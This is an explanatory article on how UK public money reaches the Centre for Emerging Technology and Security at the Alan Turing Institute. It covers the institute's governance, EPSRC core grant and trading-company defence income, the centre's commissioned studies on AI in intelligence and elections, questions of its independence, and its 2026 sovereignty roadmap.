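# UK government funding of the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute

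## What CETaS is and where it sits

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) is a policy research centre in London that studies what new technologies, especially artificial intelligence, mean for British national security. It opened in June 2022 inside the Alan Turing Institute (the Turing), the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Its researchers write public reports, run workshops and advise officials, and government bodies sometimes commission studies from them. The government funds a large part of the Turing's work, but CETaS has no published grant of its own, so any account of government spending on the centre has to start with the Turing's funding.

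### The Turing and the public bodies around it

Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London) and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder of research, founded the Turing in March 2015. It is a registered charity and a company limited by guarantee, which means it has members instead of shareholders. The six founders are still its members, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), and each has the right to one seat on the board of trustees. A member can propose a shortlist for its seat, but the board makes the appointment. There must be at least as many independent trustees as trustees in members' seats, and the independent chair has the casting vote in a tie.

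EPSRC is both the Turing's core funder and one of its members. None of the defence and intelligence bodies that work with the institute is a member, so none is entitled to a seat on its board. Any influence they have over the Turing's security research comes from working agreements, commissions and funding.

The Charity Commission's *Governing document THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* gives the charity's object as furthering education for the public benefit in "the fields of data sciences", wording that does not mention AI. The institute started with data science alone and added AI in 2017, according to its *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024). Its chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned in August 2025, and by October 2026 George Williamson was running the institute, as Stan (2026) reported in *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*.

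Several other public bodies come up repeatedly in the centre's history:

- UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) distributes most government research money. It consists of nine councils and lays its accounts before Parliament, most recently UKRI's *Annual report and accounts 2024 to 2025* (2025).
- EPSRC is the UKRI council for engineering and the physical sciences, and it pays the Turing's core grant.
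- The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was the ministry responsible for UKRI from 2023. It seems not to have lasted: Giacomelli (2026), in *After DSIT, Britain's next AI test is sovereignty*, was already writing about what comes after it.
- GCHQ is the signals intelligence agency. It collects and analyses communications, and it defends British networks through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).
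- MI5, also known as the Security Service, counters terrorism, espionage and other threats inside the UK.
- The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the research laboratory of the Ministry of Defence (MOD). Its mission is to advance technology for the benefit of UK security, as ITPro put it in *Government launches Defence Centre for AI Research*.

### Security work before CETaS

The intelligence agencies were involved with the Turing almost from the start. In the summer of 2015, a few months after the institute's incorporation, GCHQ and the Turing agreed in principle to work together. CESG, GCHQ's information security arm, published a notice titled *GCHQ research partnership with The Alan Turing Institute*. The two institutions would cooperate on training and on research into data analysis methods that could be applied "in open access and commercial environments". On that wording,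 the partnership covered methods anyone might use and excluded GCHQ's secret work. CESG also wrote that both institutions had a mission to inform policy. The notice did not provide for a policy unit, but the idea that the Turing might advise on security as well as do the mathematics dates from the beginning of the partnership.

The arrangement became a programme two years later, when the Turing announced a defence and security partnership with GCHQ and the MOD on 28 June 2017. Dstl and Joint Forces Command (the part of the MOD that then ran capabilities shared by the army, navy and air force) would also take part. Mark Briers became the programme's director. According to Research Professional News (2017), the partners would concentrate on the methods and techniques of data science, and also shared interests in intelligent data systems, securing cyberspace, and data privacy and trust. This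 agenda was technical, and only data privacy and trust was close to the questions of law and public acceptability that CETaS later took up.

In August 2022, the Turing and MI5 jointly disclosed that they had also worked together since 2017 as part of the defence and security programme. The Stack reported in *MI5 revealed as silent partner to Alan Turing Institute since 2017* that they were going public to allow "closer working" between the agency and the institute's academics. The Stack presumed that MI5 had been involved since the programme began, though the announcement gave only the year. In its 2023–24 report, the Turing described a strategic partnership with GCHQ, Dstl, the MOD and "more recently MI5", which is hard to reconcile with a collaboration dating from 2017 unless "recently" refers to the disclosure.

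CETaS opened in June 2022, two months before the MI5 announcement, so the public list of the programme's partners at its launch did not include MI5.

The programme has also taken on partners abroad. By 2023–24 it was in the fourth year of a collaboration with DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research agency. The Alan Turing Institute counted nine projects under the collaboration, on counter-terrorism, misinformation and disaster relief.

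### The launch in June 2022

techUK, the technology industry's trade association, covered the centre's opening on 8 June 2022 in *The Alan Turing Institute launches the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security* (2022). According to techUK, the centre would inform UK security policy through "evidence-based, interdisciplinary research on emerging technology issues". Paul Killworth, the government's deputy chief scientific adviser for national security, endorsed it as an innovative approach that would help to keep the UK "a leading voice in international security". techUK did not mention a funder. Killworth's endorsement is good evidence that the government wanted the centre to exist, but not evidence of who funded it.

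Two papers came out with the launch. One was an expert analysis of how disinformation had become a weapon in Russia's war in Ukraine, then in its fourth month. The other, *The Future of Open Source Intelligence for UK National Security*, was a joint paper with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence and security think tank. It made policy recommendations on the use of open source intelligence, which analysts draw from publicly available information such as social media posts. The Stack reported that the centre was launched "in collaboration with the Oxford AI Network".

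Killworth's remark is about the country's standing and doesn't explain why officials would want this work done outside government, when GCHQ and Dstl employ plenty of scientists. What the partners said and did afterwards suggests some practical reasons. MI5 said it went public to gain access to academics, which an agency can hardly have while its partnership is secret. UKRI makes a more general case for the Turing in *The Alan Turing Institute*, which describes the institute as able to give "independent, impartial, and trusted advice" to government, industry and civil society. An intelligence agency cannot easily claim the same for its own publications, especially on how far the public will accept its use of AI.

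In a summer 2026 advertisement for a research associate, the Alan Turing Institute described the CETaS team as researchers, technologists and former policymakers and practitioners, with expertise in AI, data science, cybersecurity, criminology, law and ethics. It gave the centre's mission as "to strengthen UK security through pioneering research and insights on emerging technologies", whereas the 2022 wording was about informing security policy. The change may only be a redraft, but it does place the centre slightly closer to the people it advises. The centre's tasks include advising the national security community on "effective and responsible use of AI capabilities", assessing threats such as AI-enabled disinformation, and shaping policy, for example by studying public attitudes or advising on changes to the law.

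### A unit of the Turing, with no legal existence of its own

CETaS is part of the Alan Turing Institute, not a separate company or charity. The institute's 2024–25 report mentions it only as part of the institute's own defence and national security work. In the institute's research repository, the staff page for one CETaS researcher, *Anna Knack*, lists the centre under "Defence and national security", within the institute's "Core Research". The Turing's only wholly owned subsidiary is its trading company, Turing Innovations Limited. CETaS therefore has no trustees and files no accounts, and any contract for work it is commissioned to do must be with the Turing or its trading company.

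The Turing also employs the staff. The 2026 post was a one-year contract, with a possible extension, in the institute's Defence & National Security directorate, reporting to a CETaS senior research associate. Most of the duties were typical of a think tank: designing research, writing it up for non-specialists, reviewing other people's drafts and organising workshops. The institute also asked the post holder to help find and secure "new research collaborations or funding opportunities". A centre with a secure budget would have less reason to ask that of a researcher on a one-year contract, although such clauses are common in university research.

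The government has some say over who can work there. Candidates had to be eligible for Security Check clearance, which allows regular access to secret material. The institute warned that the government's "Defence and Security Partners" might also screen them before any offer, using their name, date of birth and home address. Many posts across the wider programme need higher clearance, and for these the partners' restrictions can rule people out because of their nationality, foreign connections or place of birth. These conditions are ordinary for access to classified work, but they mean that the bodies CETaS advises, and sometimes writes about, can in effect stop it from hiring someone.

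It is easier to establish who leads the directorate than who leads the centre. In late 2025 Tim Watson was the Turing's director of science and innovation for defence and national security, and the list of senior managers in the 2024–25 report had no separate entry for CETaS. London Tech Week's undated speaker profile, *Tom Jeffery*, lists Jeffery as co-director of defence and national security, after a long government career in foreign policy and national security. Internet Policy Review's *Alexander Babuta*, also undated, gives Babuta's title as Director of National Security and Policy at the Turing. The 2026 advertisement described grades and disciplines but gave no headcount. Stockwell, Lloyd and Janjeva (2026) wrote the centre's annual forecast for that year, in *CETaS Outlook*, drawing on the team's quarterly meetings with government and industry partners.

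Students, researchers and practitioners can join the CETaS Network free of charge and receive invitations to its events, according to *Join the CETaS network* from the University of Aberdeen, a member university. Network members are not employees, so membership figures don't show how many people CETaS employs.

### How CETaS differs from its neighbours

The Turing has two other defence centres, both of which do technical research. Dstl and the Turing announced the first on 14 July 2022, five weeks after CETaS opened, in Dstl's *Launching the AI Research Centre for Defence* (2022). The centre had several names before becoming the Defence Artificial Intelligence Research centre (DARe). Its first topics included training machines without vast amounts of data, using AI in war games, managing multiple sensors and finding the limits of AI models. Dstl expected it to create at least five to eight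 academic posts from that September.

Dstl also said at the outset that the MOD would fund DARe through its chief scientific adviser. The Alan Turing Institute later dated the centre's establishment to January 2023 and named Dstl as the funder. Either way, DARe had a declared source of public money from its first announcement, which makes the silence about CETaS's funding five weeks earlier more noticeable.

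The two centres produce different kinds of work. DARe researchers have worked with King's College London and University College London on protecting software that detects malicious programs on Android phones, and with the University of Strathclyde on a mathematical method for detecting suspicious anomalies in images. CETaS has studied how senior officials respond to intelligence produced with AI, in work commissioned by GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares intelligence assessments for the prime minister and senior ministers. In its 2023–24 report, the Alan Turing Institute listed DARe among its research highlights and CETaS under "Working with policy makers".

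The AI for Cyber Defence Research Centre builds systems that defend computer networks with little human direction. London Tech Week says its team works with the NCSC to protect critical national infrastructure, such as power and water. CETaS's subjects overlap with those of both centres. It has published on autonomous cyber defence, according to the University of Aberdeen, and DARe's opening list of topics included ethics. But the two centres develop and test the technology, while CETaS studies how the state should use it or guard against it.

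People outside the field are more likely to confuse CETaS with the AI Security Institute, a part of the government that studies and tests advanced AI models. The institute is close to ministers. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). CETaS researchers have no such position. They work for a charity and reach ministers through reports, workshops and briefings, and the government has to commission any particular study it wants from them.

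## How public money reaches CETaS

The Turing gets most of its public money in two ways. EPSRC pays a core grant that supports the whole institute, and defence and intelligence bodies pay for work through the institute's trading company, Turing Innovations Limited. In the year to March 2025, the core grant brought in £17.8 million and the trading company £14.4 million, together about two-thirds of the group's income of £49.0 million. CETaS's budget more likely comes from the defence payments, but the Turing's accounts contain no figure for the centre, so it is an inference that money passes from the trading company to CETaS.

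### The core grant

The core grant comes from the government's research budget and passes through UKRI to EPSRC. The Alan Turing Institute reported in 2024 that the government had announced £100 million for it in that year's Spring Budget, after an independent panel reviewed the institute for EPSRC. EPSRC made the award in May 2024, with conditions on how the institute should change. The grant covers April 2024 to March 2029 and rises by £1 million a year, from £18 million in 2024–25 to £22 million in 2028–29, or about 5% a year before inflation.

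The Alan Turing Institute recorded £17.8 million for the first year because it repaid about £0.2 million to EPSRC after adjustments. The grant pays for core operating costs, including rent on the institute's offices in the British Library. Lease costs came to £1.15 million in 2024–25, about 6% of the grant.

The core grant rose in 2024–25 from £10.0 million the year before, but EPSRC used to pay for much of the Turing's work through separate awards. In 2021–22, the institute received £9.0 million in core funding, another £10 million towards its new strategy and £12.1 million for a programme called AI for Science and Government (Alan Turing Institute, 2022). Its income from all the research councils fell from £35.0 million that year to £22.7 million in 2024–25, and the core grant now makes up a larger share of it.

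Some of the institute's core grant may have paid for defence research, and CETaS could have received a share. The grant is unrestricted income, which the trustees can spend on anything that furthers the charity's purpose. In 2024–25 they moved £5 million from general funds, where the core grant goes, into a new fund for the institute's "grand challenges", the priority areas of its strategy, which include defence and national security. The institute spent £1.95 million from the fund that year but did not say how much went to each area.

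The centre almost certainly benefits indirectly from the core grant. It has no finance, personnel or legal department and relies on the institute's. The Turing spent £8.9 million on such support in 2024–25 and divided the cost between its programmes according to estimates of staff time.

### Turing Innovations Limited

Defence and intelligence clients instead pay Turing Innovations Limited, and the charity's staff do much of the work. The charity charges the company for their time and for other costs. These charges came to £8.5 million in 2024–25, or 60% of the company's spending. The company gives its profit to the charity, usually a year later. The £980,000 it made in 2023–24 reached the charity in 2024–25. Charities often set up trading companies for contract work because a company that donates its profit to its parent charity owes no corporation tax on it.

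The Alan Turing Institute (2023) wrote in its 2022–23 accounts that a defence and security fund "operates out of Turing Innovations Limited" and would finance the security programme. Two years later, it stated that the programme itself operates through the company.

The figures for the third of the four years below come from the company's 2023–24 accounts, which the Alan Turing Institute (2024) summarised in its own accounts. Amounts are in millions of pounds, and percentages are shares of group income.

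| Year to 31 March | Group income | Core grant | Turing Innovations income | Turing Innovations costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 51.1 | 9.0 (18%) | 2.7 (5%) | 2.2 |
| 2023 | 52.5 | 10.1 (19%) | 5.6 (11%) | 3.7 |
| 2024 | 44.2 | 10.0 (23%) | 10.3 (23%) | 9.3 |
| 2025 | 49.0 | 17.8 (36%) | 14.4 (29%) | 14.1 |

(The Turing first reported group income of £45.0 million for 2023–24, then reduced it because it had overclaimed on an EPSRC grant.)

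The company's income grew more than fivefold in three years, while the core grant roughly doubled. In 2023–24 its income slightly exceeded the core grant. But its profit fell from £2.0 million on £5.6 million of income in 2022–23 to £0.3 million on £14.4 million in 2024–25. The growth in defence income has therefore paid for more defence work and left little for the rest of the institute.

The £14.4 million that Turing Innovations Limited earned in 2024–25 may not all be government defence money, because the institute says only that the company's income includes payments from the defence and security partnership. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* lists income from government contracts of £2.67 million for 2021–22, £5.63 million for 2022–23, £9.02 million for 2023–24 and £12.94 million for 2024–25. These figures almost exactly match the company's income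 in the first two years but are about a tenth lower in the last two, which suggests that the company had gained some other customers. If all the government contracts went through the company and were for defence and security, the UK government's defence payments in 2024–25 were about £13 million.

According to Charity Commission figures, the Turing received £37.6 million in government grants and contracts in 2021–22 and £37.1 million in 2024–25, with a dip to £30.9 million in between. Contracts, through which the government buys specific work, rose from 7% of the total to 35%.

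How much each agency contributes is not public. In 2023–24 the Alan Turing Institute named eight strategic partners, including "UK Defence and Security", a collective label for GCHQ, Dstl and the MOD. Its list of grants for that year gives an amount for each of the other seven, including Accenture and the Office for National Statistics, but none for UK Defence and Security. This is consistent with the defence partners paying through the trading company, whose income appears as a single total. The following year's report added MI5 to the group, again without giving an amount.

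One defence partner, Singapore's DSO National Laboratories, paid £1.0 million directly to the charity in 2024–25 for joint work with the defence and security programme. The programme's total income is therefore slightly higher than the part that goes through the trading company, but the difference is not British public money.

### The link to CETaS

CETaS acknowledges in its reports that the defence and security programme supported them. This is the main evidence linking the centre to the trading company.

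This does not establish that the company's income pays CETaS's salaries. The acknowledgement gives no amount, and it could cover help in kind, such as access to officials, as well as money. The £8.5 million that the charity charged to the company is not broken down by centre. Some CETaS projects may also be accounted for in what the Alan Turing Institute calls its "other research fund", which took in £5.3 million in 2024–25 from charities, businesses and government departments.

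Still, the trading company is the most likely source of most of the centre's money. CETaS belongs to the directorate that the company exists largely to serve, and it carries out studies for government clients, which is the kind of work the company sells. If the core grant were the main source, the Turing would be paying for security policy research out of general funds while its dedicated, fast-growing security income went elsewhere, which is possible but would be odd. A breakdown of the £8.5 million by centre would settle the question.

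### What CETaS might cost

The Alan Turing Institute does not state a budget for CETaS in its 2024–25 annual report. The lists of grants received since the centre opened have no entry for it either, although they include awards as small as a few tens of thousands of pounds.

In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked how the government would stop a new cyber-defence programme from taking money from the Alan Turing Institute's non-defence AI research. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied on 12 November that ministers' proposed reforms would build on the institute's existing strengths (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).

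Government contract notices and replies to freedom of information requests are more likely to contain a figure, since either could give the price of a single commissioned report. But GCHQ and MI5 are outside the Freedom of Information Act, and other departments can withhold information about either agency. A request to the MOD or Dstl about their own contracts is more likely to succeed.

Without a budget for CETaS, the Turing's average costs give a rough sense of its scale. The institute spent £31.5 million on staff in 2024–25 and had an average of 433 employees, or about £72,700 each. Including all its other running costs except grants to other organisations raises the figure to about £100,000 each. CETaS has no published headcount, but a team of 20, for example, would cost between £1.5 million and £2.0 million a year at these rates, which is 10% to 14% of what Turing Innovations Limited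 spent.

This is not an estimate of the real budget, because the number 20 is only illustrative and the average covers everyone from administrators to the chief executive. The accounts do provide a loose upper limit on CETaS's staff costs. If the charity recovers all of those costs from the trading company, they cannot have exceeded the £8.5 million it charged for the entire programme, and the other defence centres presumably accounted for a good part of that.

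### Money that the Turing passes on

The Turing passes some of the public money it receives to other organisations. In 2024–25 it awarded them £14.6 million in grants, a quarter of its spending. Most went to universities, led by Exeter with £1.9 million and Oxford with £1.5 million. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre received £477,000. The institute does not explain why, but the payment shows that money can flow in both directions between the institute and the intelligence agencies.

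The defence and security programme also commissions research from outside. In the Alan Turing Institute's *Defence & Security Grand Challenge* (2024), a call for proposals that closed on 2 September 2024, the programme offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on AI security. The call was part of a multi-year effort that the institute was running closely with government agencies. The programme sought outside experts for three to six months, with all work to be finished by 31 March 2025. Applicants could propose an extension of up to a year, but the institute did not guarantee funding for it.

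The programme would pay universities the full economic cost of the research, meaning its direct costs plus a share of the university's overheads. This was generous, as UK research councils normally pay 80% of that. Teams could charge for salaries, computing, travel and open access publication. VAT applied, and the successful teams would work under a research service agreement. These terms make the awards look more like purchases than grants, and they may well appear in the accounts among the trading company's costs.

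The call's questions were mostly mathematical. The institute wanted a theorist to lead each project and preferred analytical results to experimental ones. It asked, for example, whether anyone could detect tampering with a model from its behaviour alone, and whether shrinking a model to run on a phone makes it easier to attack. It also encouraged teams to report approaches that failed, which academics seldom publish. A smaller part of the call covered topics closer to CETaS's interests, including how research on AI security could influence standards and regulation, and how organisations might share knowledge of cyber incidents driven by AI.

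Even so, the Turing was using the call to fund external teams, so CETaS, which is part of the institute, was not an intended recipient. The centre could have helped to frame the questions or used the results.

The Laboratory for AI Security Research is a partnership between government, universities and companies to study security threats related to AI. The government launched it in November 2024 with £8.22 million. The Alan Turing Institute was a founding member, according to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr. The £8.22 million was for the whole partnership, and the institute did not publish its own share. If the institute received some of the money in 2024–25, it most likely appears in the income of Turing Innovations Limited, because the list of research grants has no entry for the laboratory. The institute does not mention CETaS in connection with the laboratory. The laboratory's money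 may have reached CETaS through the wider programme, but there is no documented payment.

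## What CETaS produces and how independent it is

A 2024 report on how intelligence analysts should use AI is the best documented of the studies that government bodies have commissioned from CETaS. The public record covers it from the clients' question to the government's reply.

### The study for GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation

GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation wanted to know how analysts should present AI-based intelligence to decision-makers such as ministers and the most senior civil servants. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) answers this question, based on research conducted between June 2023 and January 2024. It uses the term "AI-enriched intelligence" for any insight that came wholly or partly from machine learning, including large language models.

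In 2004 Lord Butler's review of the intelligence on Iraqi weapons found that several official assessments before the war had not reflected the limits of the evidence behind them. The government responded by creating a Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets common standards for analysts. Analysts now use the Probability Yardstick, which ties words such as "likely" to ranges of probability, and a separate rating for their confidence in each judgement. Hughes and colleagues asked whether this system would still work when some of the evidence came from a machine.

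The researchers reviewed the literature and spoke to 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials in interviews and focus groups. In January 2024, they ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials from several departments worked through a fictional election security crisis. The evidence the officials received included made-up results from an imaginary but technically plausible AI classifier.

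The officials questioned the AI results much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. An AI result could prompt them to investigate, but they would not take drastic action on it alone, and they wanted confirmation from sources a person could interpret. Officials with technical knowledge led the conversation, which shut others out of parts of it. One official who knew little about AI "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

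Sixteen people in a single exercise is a small sample. Hughes and colleagues acknowledged that the officials might have behaved differently because researchers were watching. Any such effect probably made the officials seem more cautious than they usually are, since people don't want to look credulous in front of colleagues.

The study also covered how AI can mislead analysts. A model becomes less reliable as the world changes from what its training data describes. If one model's output feeds into another, errors can build up. AI can also strengthen human biases. For example, if an early AI report predicts an imminent attack, ministers may keep that warning in mind even after human analysts conclude that the risk is lower.

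Avoiding AI also has risks. The common standards require analysts to cover the available evidence comprehensively, but there is now far more of it than people can read. Hughes and colleagues concluded that analysts who refuse to use AI could breach that standard and miss important patterns.

Their main practical proposal was to simplify the technical information in stages as it moves towards ministers:

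1. The analyst starts with detailed measures of the model, such as its error rates and the origin of its training data.
2. The analyst reduces these to two: how accurate the model is, and how consistent it has been in the past.
3. Those two produce a single rating of "statistical confidence".
4. That rating helps the analyst choose the Yardstick term and the confidence statement that ministers read.

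A single rating would spare ministers a technical explanation of machine learning, and it fits the way analysts already handle human sources. But it can hide the reason for a weakness. A model with a poor record and one with hardly any record might get similar ratings, though they call for different kinds of caution. The paper's proposal for layered reporting partly deals with this, because officials who wanted the technical detail could ask for it.

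Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations. Besides layered reporting, they wanted the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment to write guidance on how to describe AI-related uncertainty and when to mention AI. They called for a review of analysts' training needs, basic AI training for decision-makers, and short optional briefings before high-stakes meetings. The most demanding recommendation was a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in intelligence analysis. They wrote that the agencies had detailed policies on AI, but that the government had no agreed minimum technical standards for the systems it used.

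In a news release of 23 April 2024, the government called the study independent and welcomed its support for AI. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, promised to "carefully consider" the findings, a promise that did not commit the government to any of the six recommendations. The release covered training, guidance and monitoring but left out the accreditation programme and the lack of minimum standards, the least comfortable parts of the study for the government. Dowden left office that July, when his party lost the general election.

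The findings about officials' attitudes are now mainly of historical interest. The paper predicted that highly complex systems that people could not interpret would become available "in the near future", and these are now in everyday use. It also predicted that officials would ask for less reassurance as AI became familiar. If that was right, officials in 2026 are probably less wary than the 16 who took part in January 2024. The case for accreditation would then be stronger, because officials would do less of the checking themselves.

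### AI and the 2024 elections

The centre's election research was aimed more at regulators, social media companies and Parliament than at the intelligence agencies. CETaS published the first report before the British general election of July 2024. Its researchers found AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, according to TechInformed. They saw little effect on specific results but worried about wider damage from deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), which could be used to harass people online or fake endorsements of candidates. The researchers urged Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the Electoral Commission to address such deception, according to The Independent's *Action needed to protect election from AI disinformation, study says*.

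The centre published its final report after the American presidential election in November. By then it had studied elections in places including the UK, the European Union, Taiwan and India, and had found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed a result. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, the centre found far more viral AI disinformation in the United States than elsewhere, though still only a moderate amount.

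A finding of "no measurable effect" is weaker reassurance than it may seem, because counting fakes, or the people who saw them, does not establish how anyone voted. Social media companies hold much of the data that would help. *Lessons Learned* (Stockwell, 2025) says the law should require platforms to provide data on harmful disinformation campaigns. Such data would make a future finding of this kind more convincing.

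They also asked the government to review defamation, privacy and electoral law, and to look for gaps in the powers of Ofcom and the Electoral Commission. They found that few people had used existing digital literacy programmes, so they proposed compulsory lessons in primary and secondary schools on deepfakes, checking content and how algorithms work, according to National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute urges action after widespread election disinformation campaigns*.

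The 2024 findings describe an earlier generation of tools. In a year with more than 100 national elections, Stockwell (2025) returned to the subject in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* because the tools had evolved rapidly. By then the concern had widened from fake videos of politicians to scams and to chatbots that pass on planted falsehoods.

### Protecting university research

*Securing the UK's AI Research Ecosystem* (2025) examines the theft of British AI research by hostile states. CETaS led the study and wrote it with academics from Cardiff University's Security, Crime and Innovation Institute. The threats it covers include espionage, theft and dishonest collaboration, in which a research partner conceals its real purpose. AI research is an attractive target partly because it can involve sensitive data and partly because civilian techniques can have military uses (Say, *Alan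 Turing Institute warns of security risk to AI research*).

The researchers found that awareness of the risks varied across universities and that academics had little incentive to follow the government's existing guidance. Academics are under pressure to publish, while security may require them to delay publication or turn down a partner. Cardiff University's *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025) says the report made 13 recommendations to government and academia, and TechRadar's *Nation-state threats are targeting UK AI research* says these included a classified mapping exercise. In ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations*, Megan Hughes, lead author of the 2024 intelligence study, called a change in culture "long overdue".

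More security would suit the agencies that support CETaS, especially MI5, but many academics, probably including some at the Turing's founding universities, would welcome it less. The report therefore put the centre on the agencies' side of an argument that divides the Turing's partners. The researchers may still be right about the threat, and their finding about incentives is also a criticism of the government, whose guidance was not changing behaviour.

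### How independent CETaS is from the agencies

The agencies' most obvious influence is over which questions CETaS studies. GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned the 2024 study, which depended on access to officials. The study excluded operational decisions and the use of AI-enriched intelligence to justify investigations or support warrant applications, though it recommended the latter as a topic for future research. These are the uses that most directly affect people under investigation. Hughes and colleagues did not say who set these limits, and a seven-month project could not cover everything, but the limits focused the study on how AI could serve senior officials.

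Secrecy also limited the report, which states that an unclassified publication could not discuss how far the assessment bodies had already adopted AI. Without that information, outsiders cannot judge how urgently the missing minimum standards were needed.

The centre also has close personal and professional ties to its clients. The director of GCHQ and the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee wrote the foreword to the 2024 study and called it "groundbreaking". Amy Harland, one of the study's four authors, was a serving diplomat working on digital change at the Foreign Office, including the adoption of AI. Another, Richard Carter, ran a company specialising in cooperation between people and machines. In 2023 he had written a CETaS article on language models with GCHQ's chief data scientist, named only as "Adam C".

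People with this experience know how intelligence work is done, and a team with no government contacts could hardly have run an exercise with 16 senior officials. But they are also likely to share their clients' assumptions. The study's first finding was that AI is valuable for intelligence work, as GCHQ's director also argued in the foreword. The finding may still be right, but it is weak evidence that CETaS is independent.

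The study has some safeguards against client influence, including a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the Turing or any other organisation. CETaS published it in full, with its methods and references, so outside experts can challenge the reasoning. They cannot check the interviews, which the authors attribute to unnamed government participants. They also cannot tell from the published study whether a client asked for changes to a draft or commissioned other work that stayed private. Outside co-authors help most when they have no stake in the client's decisions, which is truer of the Cardiff academics than of Harland, who worked for the government that the study was advising.

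The criticism in CETaS's reports is better evidence of its independence than the disclaimer. CETaS publicly told the government that the government lacked minimum standards for its own AI systems, that electoral law needed review and that official research security guidance was not working. Still, security officials could accept much of this criticism. An official who wants money for testing AI systems, for instance, might welcome an outside finding that testing is inadequate. Stronger evidence would be a commissioned study that found an agency's own use of AI unlawful or useless, and that the agency still allowed CETaS to publish.

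The centre's independence matters especially for its 2025 survey of public attitudes to national security data processing. Agencies that want to analyse more personal data benefit from evidence that the public accepts it, but a survey they ran themselves would not be credible. Because these agencies also support the centre's work, the wording of the questions and the full results matter more than in an ordinary opinion poll.

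### The sovereignty roadmap and the Turing's own interests

The centre's work on AI sovereignty, a country's ability to control the technology it relies on, raises a different conflict of interest because the Turing itself could gain. The subject became pressing in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the American company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, as Lawfare described that October. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* treats the shutdown of one of them, Fable 5, as a perfect example of the risk to Britain.

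CETaS had already argued that Britain should not rely solely on larger AI models. In April 2026 its researchers predicted that the next advances in AI would come from combining techniques and from hybrid and specialised systems, and were unlikely to come from larger models alone (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race*). This conclusion is convenient for a country that cannot match American spending, but it could still be correct.

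The roadmap, which followed in November 2026, proposes a British open-weight model and fallback suppliers in case Britain loses access to a foreign model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numerical values the model learned in training, so others can download it and run it on their own machines. A foreign government or company could not switch it off remotely. Users would still need chips and electricity, and an old copy would fall behind newer models unless someone paid to keep improving it. Publication cannot be undone, and hostile states could use the model too.

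Fallback suppliers address the more immediate problem of a cut-off. A department that has already tested a second supplier can switch to it, though the new model may be worse. But the fallback gives little protection if both suppliers are American and covered by the same export order.

The Turing offers to take a central technical role in the national model, which would bring it work, influence and perhaps money. Its own policy centre is therefore recommending a project from which it could benefit. A month earlier, the Turing's chief executive, George Williamson, had argued publicly that Britain needed its own AI, as Stan reported. The institute was already involved in a similar project, Lumen Sovereign, a model that the British company Cosine is developing under the government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme. Cosine planned to train it entirely on Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer.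 IT Brief UK's *Cosine assembles UK coalition for sovereign AI model* (2026) names the Turing as a coalition partner, but lists it separately from the companies that had signed memoranda of understanding for the design phase.

Sources outside the Turing also support the general case for sovereignty. In October 2026 the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, urged the government to draw up a sovereignty plan. It warned that Britain could otherwise become merely a valuable customer for other countries' AI (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*). The Institute for Public Policy Research, a separate think tank, considers it realistic that critical systems could be cut off, but says it is unclear how much control a country can achieve (*Locked in*).

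Even if Britain is too dependent on foreign AI, it does not follow that it should build a national model, or that the Turing should help lead the work. Ministers could compare the cost of building a new model with the cost of adapting an existing open-weight one, and invite universities and companies to compete with the Turing for the technical role. They would need advice from people outside the institute on both decisions.

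## How the Turing's restructuring and turn to defence affected CETaS

CETaS remained part of the Turing through the restructuring. When the institute announced a smaller research programme in October 2025, it named CETaS as part of its existing security work, and the centre continued to publish in 2026. The institute as a whole changed much more. Between 2024 and 2026 it ended most of its projects and its chief executive left, while ministers and its main funder pressed it to prioritise defence.

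Neither ministers nor UKRI can give the Turing orders, because it is a charity and its trustees decide its strategy. But EPSRC can attach conditions to the core grant, review progress halfway through and decline to renew it. Kedar Pandya, the EPSRC director who signed off the 2024 review of the Turing, was also an advisory member of the institute's board, though not a trustee.

### The 2024 review and its conditions

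An independent panel chaired by Nick Jennings reviewed the institute between May and December 2023. Its report, EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), became public in April 2024, when Times Higher Education covered it in *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024). The panel praised the research but found serious problems in how the institute was run. Each board member could veto decisions, which gave the founding universities great power even though they no longer contributed core funding. Some academics elsewhere saw the Turing as a competitor for grants. The panel also struggled to work out how the institute had spent its core funding.

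It set four conditions for future core funding:

1. The institute had to revise its governance by the end of 2024, so that it acted for the whole country and not mainly for its founders.
2. It had to explain what its new strategy, Turing 2.0, would do and achieve.
3. It had to write an implementation plan with milestones and performance indicators, including which existing activities would stop.
4. It had to produce a five-year financial plan covering all its income and spending.

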